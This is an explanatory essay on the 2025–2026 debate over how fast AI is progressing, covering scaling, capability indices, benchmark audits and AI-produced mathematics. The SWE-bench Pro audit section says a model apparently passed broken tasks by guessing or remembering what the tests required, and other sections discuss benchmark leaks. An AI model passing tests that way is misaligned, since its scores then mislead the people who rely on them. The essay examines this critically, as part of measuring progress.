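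GPT-5's training run was also probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI, a research institute, attributes this to time pressure. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch believes OpenAI took a smaller model and scaled up its post-training until it ran short of training problems, or of computing power or time for experiments. Doing the same with a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken too long. Epoch expected GPT-6 to return to larger runs.

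### The wall, or the trend

Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022, and in early 2024 he correctly predicted that the year would bring no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. When GPT-5 did appear, he called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming, and pointed out that it still broke the rules of chess. He thought the launch confirmed that adding data and computing power would not produce general intelligence.

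Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argued in *The New Yorker* that August that the excitement over AI rested on the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which came from pre-training. In his account, the companies turned to post-training when pre-training failed to produce another such leap. He compared post-training to souping up a car, which makes it faster but doesn't turn it into a different vehicle, and he thought people should plan for AI that improves only modestly.

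This argument is persuasive because OpenAI had the money and the motive to build a much bigger GPT-5 and chose not to. If a model of GPT-4.5's size had been worth the price, OpenAI would presumably have built on it.

Epoch's account weakens the inference, though, because it gives a reason for the choice other than a scaling wall. Early in 2025 reasoning training was new and cheap, so an extra dollar did more there than in pre-training. A company under pressure would make that choice even if pre-training still followed Kaplan's curve. Marcus's and Newport's arguments both depend on GPT-5 being a test of what scale could do. If Epoch is right, the real test was GPT-4.5, which outperformed the model before it.

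The short-timeline camp also answered that people were comparing GPT-5 with the wrong model. OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and each had made GPT-5 less surprising. Somebody who switched straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have gone from a chatbot that failed most competition mathematics problems to one that solved nearly all of them. Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) that OpenAI was finding that improvements no longer mattered much to the average ChatGPT user, because older models could already answer the average question. Most of that year's progress was in coding agents, which few journalists or policymakers used. Hashim accepted that each advance had been incremental but thought the total was huge.

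Both camps could therefore explain why users were unimpressed, so user reaction can't settle the disagreement. One side also had to assume that ordinary users notice most real progress, which is doubtful once a model answers everyday questions well.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A better check is to put all the models on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, 37 of them according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. No model has taken every test, and a plain average would punish models that took only the hard ones. Epoch therefore borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory, which assumes that

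score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When α is 1, a model exactly as capable as the benchmark is difficult scores 50%. A model one unit more capable scores 73%, two units 88% and three units 95%. Epoch finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the known scores together, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

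| Model | Release | ECI | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The top score on the index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, roughly twice the earlier rate. If the earlier rate had continued from GPT-4, the top score would have been near 144 when GPT-5 came out. Todd notes the irony that the faster trend began in 2024, when people were saying pre-training had hit a wall.

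Epoch AI dates the speed-up to about the time reasoning models arrived, and notes that within the same few months companies used more reinforcement learning and models spent more computing power on each answer. In an analysis added in late 2026 to the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) writes that the speed-up was at first almost entirely OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025. This fits the view that reasoning training was a new source of gains that companies reached at different times.

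So the forecast that AI would soon stop improving, at least as benchmarks measure it, was wrong. Epoch's index can't show much beyond that, because the size of the gaps between its scores depends on an S-shaped curve that Epoch chose by convention. On every benchmark, the curve counts a rise from 73% to 88% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%. Another curve might fit the benchmark scores about as well but change the size of the gaps. The order of the models would hardly change, but claims that progress is "twice as fast" depend on the size of the gaps.

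The apparent acceleration also depends on the choice of tests. Researchers write new benchmarks to separate current models, so the tests change as the models do. Epoch found one index that shows no acceleration. It is built from WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and a single straight line fits its results best. Epoch suggests that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task. If so, some of the acceleration elsewhere reflects what companies chose to train their models on.

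The scale also has no point that marks AGI. A reader who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that benchmarks measure the wrong skill can accept every number in the table without changing their timeline.

### What thinking costs

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, accepts that the new models are better but asks what the improvement costs. In his essays, he calculated that a large share of the gains since o1 came from letting models think longer. A company pays for pre-training once and spreads that cost over all its users, but it pays for run-time thinking with every question, so the cost of thinking per question doesn't fall just because more people use the model.

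Ord thinks reinforcement learning scales poorly as well. He estimated from the companies' published charts that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning gives about the same improvement as a threefold increase in thinking time. Such an increase added little to the total cost of training while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of it. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times larger. Ord has since argued that some AI agents already cost nearly as much per hour as a person. If he is right, the fast trend since 2024 includes a one-time gain that companies have nearly used up.

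Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes how much of the progress came this way. A reader of that post suggested checking whether the cost of running the models is doubling faster than the length of task they can do. Prices for a fixed level of ability have also fallen very quickly, as they did for the ARC puzzles. Todd estimates that a coding agent in 2026 could do an hour's programming for about 30 cents, while a person would charge $30.

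Part of Ord's argument still holds. Falling prices make last year's abilities cheap, but his concern is the newest abilities, which are still expensive when they first appear. Todd himself notes in his article that Anthropic's Mythos model cost about five times as much as the one before it, and that the rental price of AI chips rose 30% in four months after years of decline. The evidence is therefore stronger that frontier ability has become expensive to use than that its growth must soon slow down.

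### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy also had a long timeline, but for different reasons. In October 2025 he told Patel that AGI was about a decade away, using a definition close to the one in OpenAI's charter. He thought the remaining problems were hard but solvable, and did not argue that progress had hit a wall. Among them, he said, agents could not learn continually from experience, could not use a computer the way a person does, and were not intelligent enough in ways he found difficult to pin down.

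His argument rests partly on experience. He had just written a small ChatGPT-like system from scratch and found coding agents of little help, because the code was unlike the common patterns they handle well. At Tesla, he had watched self-driving cars go from impressive demonstration to dependable product. He described this as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. He also called reinforcement learning a poor way to learn, because the model gets one signal at the end of a long attempt, and that signal is used to credit every step, including the mistaken ones.

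Long-timeline readers widely quoted Karpathy's ten-year forecast. He said it was five to ten times more pessimistic than what one heard at AI parties in San Francisco, but still optimistic compared with the views of people who dismiss AI.

His complaint about coding agents was soon outdated. In January 2026 he reported that agents were writing about 80% of his code, up from about 20% in November. His point about reliability does not depend on this change, because an unsupervised system has to make fewer errors than one whose code a programmer checks line by line.

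### OpenAI publishes its loss curve

Until late 2026, nobody outside the companies could check whether pre-training had stalled. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the loss of 13 OpenAI models on code from the company's private codebase. He argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from pre-training, and proposes that developers use loss to set common safety limits.

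GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or about 40%. By 2026 OpenAI's models were below 0.8, and the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics was at about 0.76, or 47%.

The chart's evidence on a scaling wall comes from the years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.3. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. The loss then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the points and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about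 seven times as fast.

Kaplan, who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied twelve days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and objected that loss ignores everything reinforcement learning adds. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports the figures he used, which set the loss of OpenAI's models against their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI:

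| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

These four rows explain most of the dispute over GPT-4.5. The bigger model predicted text better than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher on the index. Reasoning training raised o1's score by more than 15 points and o3's by 22, with almost no change in loss. The 2024 press reports were right that OpenAI was getting little from pre-training, but it was a mistake to infer that its models would stop improving.

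The stall did not extend to the whole industry. When Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, The Information credited its gains to better pre-training and noted that OpenAI had recently struggled there. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) attributes the sudden drop in OpenAI's loss to the company failing to scale up pre-training for two years, fixing the problem around March 2026, and then applying two years of saved-up research at once. If so, the steep drop reflects catching up and should level off when the backlog is gone. OpenAI's own explanation overlaps with this. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a footnote in which the company credits the drop mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to AI automating the work. Pachocki nonetheless thinks a rush of fundamental advances in pre-training could come as soon as 2027.

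Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but notes that the test set is small, and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which could hide some progress in the years when the curve is flat. The test also consists entirely of code, so a company could lower its loss by training on a larger share of code without making the model better at anything else.

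Raschka took the chart as proof that pre-training is not plateauing, a conclusion that fits 2026 much better than the three years before it. He also asked for a version with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. That version would be more useful in the debate over a scaling wall, because Kaplan's law relates loss to compute, and a flat stretch over time may only mean that nobody trained a bigger model. OpenAI has not published one. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, many of them far fewer. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that figure, so at Anthropic, at least, a large part of the progress since GPT-4 has come from better methods rather than enormous training runs.

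## Rapid gains on GPQA, SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam

AI companies also report scores on tests of expert knowledge and programming. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers published three that were very hard for the models of the time. Models have since overtaken human experts on GPQA and come close to the practical ceiling of SWE-bench Verified. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are climbing fast but still have room to rise.

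### What the tests contain

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in November 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had or were studying for doctorates. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Other experts in the same field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question.

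SWE-bench, from Princeton University researchers, also dates from late 2023. Each problem is a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. Hidden tests then check that the change works and breaks nothing else. Claude 2, the best model the researchers tried, solved under 2% of the problems.

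Some of those problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems. The 500 that were kept became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33% of these, about twice its score on the original set. The engineers estimated that only 45 of the 500 would take an experienced programmer more than an hour.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Their *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes how nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries competed for $500,000 in prizes by writing questions that leading models could not answer. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models. Human reviewers cut these to 2,500, of which 41% are mathematics. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's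 tail supports. The organisers published no human score, and a specialist in one field would fail most of the questions from other fields.

| Test | Human experts | Early score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 65% | 39% (GPT-4, 2023) | 78% (o1, September 2024); 94% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| SWE-bench Verified | none | 33% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 74.9% (GPT-5, August 2025); 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) |
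| Humanity's Last Exam | none | 8.0% (o1, January 2025) | 25.3% (GPT-5, August 2025); about 61% (September 2026, text-only questions) |

The later GPQA scores cover only the 198 questions with the most reliable answers. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best early score on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, 13.4%.

### How the camps read the scores

Short-timeline writers focus on how quickly models improved on each test. Models went from well below the experts on GPQA to above them in about ten months, and from 2% on SWE-bench to about 80% on its cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, in just over two years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) and the general public had expected far too little progress,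 AI experts had expected too little, and the leaders of AI companies had expected slightly too much.

Long-timeline writers think that when a model beats a test, the result mostly reflects flaws in the test. One worry is contamination, where the model saw the questions or answers during training. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor cited an experiment with easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 solved all ten problems published before its training cutoff and none of the ten published after it. Long-timeline writers also point to wrong answer keys and, as with the bar exam, to the difference between answering exam questions and doing a job.

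*Humanity's Last Exam*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, says a high score would show expert performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own or was AGI. Similarly, METR researcher Becker (2025) argues in the talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* that a model scoring 50% on GPQA is about halfway between guessing and an expert, but that this doesn't show what the model can do.

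The camps disagree about whether flaws in the tests made models look better than they are. Several audits have found both flaws that raised scores and flaws that lowered them.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test it had helped to create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

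They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests rejected correct solutions that weren't written in one particular way. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so correct fixes that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description never mentioned. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

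The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the full set of 500. If nobody could solve them fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, close to the record of 80.9%. OpenAI noted that the best score had risen only six points in six months, but this might have reflected a limit of the test rather than a slowdown in AI.

OpenAI also found leaks, which can inflate scores. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem for up to 15 turns, and a judge model rated how much they revealed. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact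 details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a problem's identification number.

Those 31 problems are worth about six points, so leaks may have raised the top scores noticeably. OpenAI found that models remember some problems, but it did not estimate how often this helped them or how much it raised their scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also held the record at the time, so OpenAI had something to gain from retiring the test. But OpenAI published its examples in enough detail for anyone to check.

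OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find tests that rejected good code. Tests that accepted bad code would mostly belong to problems o3 had passed, which the audit did not include.

### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI audited that test too and withdrew its recommendation.

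OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of 286 suspicious tasks that an automated filter picked out. In one, AI agents with access to each project's code investigated the tasks and passed them to a researcher for the final decision, who judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of all the tasks). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. As before, many tasks had tests that were too strict or descriptions that left out requirements. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers thought this was the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the AI review found it in 4.1%.

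The 80.3% pass rate is about 587 tasks. To reach it, the model must have passed at least 56 of the tasks the AI review called broken, or at least 105 of those the engineers called broken, even if it solved every sound task. Weak tests can explain only about half to two-thirds of these passes. Unless the reviewers were too harsh, the model must have passed the rest by guessing or remembering what the tests required. The 80.3% score therefore includes some undeserved passes and leaves out some good code that failed the tests.

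Leaks still don't easily explain the rise on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI found some, but they were rarer and milder than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. The broken tasks don't easily explain the rise either, because they were already there when the best models passed 23%. Contamination and bad tests make the scores themselves unreliable, but most of the 57-point gain probably came from better models.

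### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using its own literature-search agent and outside experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half. The rest depended on interpretation. The Decoder reported that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The organisers checked a health-related subset themselves and estimated an error rate of 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as wrong.

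The way the organisers chose questions explains much of this. Suppose experts submit 100 questions and 5 of them have a wrong official answer. If models can solve 80% of the 95 sound questions, the difficulty check removes 76 of them and keeps 19. It keeps all 5 bad ones, because a model that gives the true answer to a bad question is marked wrong. Now 5 of the 24 remaining questions have wrong answers, about 21%, up from 5%. Any test that keeps only the questions models get wrong will raise its error rate in this way, and the increase is larger when the models are better.

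*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, confirming 668 as they stood, correcting 1,143 and leaving 689 unresolved. Many corrections changed only the worked explanation, which doesn't affect scores, but others changed the answer. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each word. If the same model does both jobs, it should accept every word, so the acceptance rate is exactly 1. The official answer was less than 1 because its writer had counted tiny numerical differences that come from the chip using two different routines for the calculation, not from the method itself.

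With the corrections, every model Zhai and colleagues tested did better. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40.4% to 48.2% on the text-only questions, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 24.9% to 36.4%. On the questions whose wording or answer they had changed, GPT-5.2 went from 14.4% to 52.5%. The models' ranking stayed the same apart from one tie. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes some of the models they tested. They used model answers as evidence when looking for errors, and although human experts made the final decisions, the corrections may still lean towards what models tend to say.

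Errors remained in the exam in September 2026. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, includes a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions, 16 of which had official answers that were wrong or physically impossible. If the error rate across the whole exam is between 16% and 30%, a perfect solver would score about 70% to 84%, so a model that scores 61% has less room to improve than it seems.

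The known errors in Humanity's Last Exam mainly make scores understate ability. Leaks could still inflate the scores, because the questions have been public since early 2025. The organisers therefore list models released after that date separately and keep a private set of questions to check for leaks.

### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

The long-timeline camp's best evidence comes from the people who maintain the projects. In August 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. In 38% of attempts its code passed the project's own tests, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to use, because it lacked tests or documentation or was badly written.

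METR followed this up in March 2026 with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it into the project.) Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, and would have rejected about half of those that passed the automated tests. METR had adjusted that figure because the maintainers also accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already merged.

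Becker explains the gap by saying that automated tests are easy to run but don't measure whether other programmers will be able to build on the code. A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified therefore overstates how often a model does the whole job. METR's study doesn't show that models can't learn to do it, because the models were from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, while a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. The share of changes that maintainers would accept also rose with newer models, though apparently more slowly than the test scores.

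### Why a rise from 2% to 4% can be large

Even a sound test can mislead people about the speed of progress, because percentage points do not measure equal steps. Epoch AI's index, as described earlier, assumes that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve as its capability grows. On that curve, equal gains in capability multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same amount. If each step multiplies the odds by about 2.1, a model that starts at 2% moves like this:

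| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 29% | 46% | 65% | 80% | 89% | 95% |

Progress here is constant, but it looks slow, then sudden, then slow again. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as much as going from 10% to 12%.

Forecasters who extend the first few steps in a straight line will expect the test to last for decades. Todd, who has fairly short timelines, writes that he made this mistake. In August 2025 he forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming, would be 23% by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average forecast of experts, superforecasters and the public, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. A low first score misled sceptics in the same way if they took it to mean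 the skill was far off.

Gains in the middle of the curve, by contrast, can look larger than they are. The jump from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro looks huge, but on a log-odds scale it is the same size as a rise from 2% to about 22%. The first version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) called it plausible that models would pass 50% on the exam by the end of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scored 40.4% on the text-only questions and 48.2% on the corrected version of the exam, just below that threshold.

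The curve also assumes that a score near zero reflects real ability, which is not always true. About 24% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are multiple choice with at least five options, so a model that knew nothing could get up to about 5% of the exam right by guessing. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%, and the organisers warned against reading much into small changes at that level. A model is very unlikely to fix a bug in a large program by luck, so a rise from 2% to 4% on SWE-bench would have been real evidence of progress.

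## Competition and research mathematics

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, asked superforecasters and subject experts how likely an AI was to reach a gold-medal score by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published their own odds that year because they disagreed about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps.

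Forecasters expected milestones in research mathematics even later. Todd cites a December 2024 survey that asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each solution. Mathematicians had solved only one before 2026.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
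|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold-medal score in July 2025 |
| Experts, 2022 | 8.6% | same |
| Christiano, 2022 | 8% | same |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | at least 16% | same |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Median year of about 2054 for a Millennium-type problem | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, September 2026 |
| Todd | 7% chance of the same by December 2027 | same |

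Yudkowsky gave a gold medal at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result favours Yudkowsky's jumpier picture of progress, though he too had thought it would probably not happen. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, counts the superforecasters' forecast as evidence that the short-timeline camp has the better record on capabilities, although he doubts that superintelligence is close.

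### The 2025 Olympiad

Olympiad contestants sit two papers of four and a half hours, each with three problems, and write full proofs worth up to seven points apiece. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental system had solved the first five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42. That was the threshold for gold, which 67 of the 630 students reached.

A year earlier DeepMind's systems had scored 28, one point short of gold. People had first translated those problems into a formal language, and the systems had needed up to three days for some of them. In 2025 both companies' systems read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit.

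DeepMind had arranged for the Olympiad's coordinators to mark its answers by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI instead asked three former medallists to mark its proofs independently and agree on each score. The organisers confirmed DeepMind's marks but said they could not check either company's methods, including how much computing power it used or whether people helped.

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist and former Olympiad gold medallist, warned that an Olympiad score means little unless the conditions are known. He imagined a team leader who gives the students several days, rewrites the questions, lets them work together, and submits only the best answer or quietly withdraws if none is good. Students who would miss a bronze medal under the normal rules might then win gold. He said he would not comment on companies' self-reported results unless they had disclosed their methods in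 advance.

Reported results for Google's public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad varied widely with how researchers ran it. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, gave it the problems, and it earned 13 points, below bronze. Two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, then had the same model repeatedly check and rewrite its answers, with short hints on two problems, and reported that it solved five of the six.

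Gary Marcus called OpenAI's result genuinely impressive. He asked how the company had trained the model, what each problem had cost, and whether the ability would be useful to the general public. OpenAI has not answered the first two questions in detail.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI published FrontierMath in November 2024 to test mathematics closer to research. More than 60 mathematicians wrote several hundred new problems with answers that are hard to guess and that a program can check. The best models at the time solved under 2%. Terence Tao, who had seen some of the hardest problems, expected AI to be unable to solve them for at least several years. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems meant to take even specialists a long time.

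When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath. On the same day, Epoch revised its paper to disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this, and in January they learned that OpenAI also had most of the questions and answers. Epoch apologised for its lack of openness and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping some of them back as a check.

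Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI had used more computing power per problem and tested on 180 problems rather than Epoch's 290. As with the ARC puzzles, the released model was also a different version. Those differences could explain the gap without any cheating. Later results also count against cheating. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 Tier 4 problems that Epoch had kept from the company, but only 5 of the 28 that the company had access to. If OpenAI had trained on the answers, the model should have done better on the second group.

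FrontierMath, like the tests of expert knowledge, had wrong answers. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of the problems, which left 43 problems in Tier 4. The best Tier 4 score at launch, on the old set, was about 5%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The corrections can't account for much of the rise, because even if errors had put 42% of the old problems out of reach, a model able to solve the rest would have scored 58%.

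Todd had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. He had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The research results of 2026 depend on Lean, a program that dates from 2013. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking that a long proof needs. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and previously accepted results. People still have to confirm that the coded theorem matches the original problem, because the kernel would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

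The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium problem is whether they allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Clay's official version lists four statements, and proving any one of them settles the prize question. In statements A and B, the motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. In C and D, it can break down for some smooth starting motion and some smooth outside force.

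On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof of versions C and D of the problem. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working in parallel and exchanging messages, found the proof in 88 hours. People had told separate groups of agents to try to prove each version of the problem, and later passed the most useful ideas between groups. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

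Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result was correct. Two weeks later, mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof but could learn little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans". In mid-October, The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026) reported that mathematicians still disagreed about whether OpenAI had solved the problem and that several research groups were working through the paper and code. OpenAI is not claiming the prize.

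How much the agents did on their own is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked for nearly a year on the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's viscosity, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI says it began its effort on 1 September because it heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained their drafts, and got no answer. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see the work before it was public, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

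If the model had absorbed the pair's approach, the proof would show less original thinking than OpenAI's account suggests. But the pair had solved a different problem, and OpenAI says its proofs differ significantly from theirs. The rumour probably helped in another way, because a company that learns a famous problem has just been solved knows where to spend millions of dollars on computing power. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved.

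### Hundreds of manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published only the results it thought significant, about one group for every eleven problems.

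One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The zero-free region that mathematicians had previously proved narrows as the imaginary part grows. Number theorist Alex Kontorovich, quoted in The News' *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs*, wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal".

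Verification of the manuscripts is uneven. OpenAI withdrew three a day after the release because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Lean versions existed for about 42% of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Engadget wrote that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed them. OpenAI says the proofs it has not formalised may contain errors. The claim about one prompt and one agent is even harder to check. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat it as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

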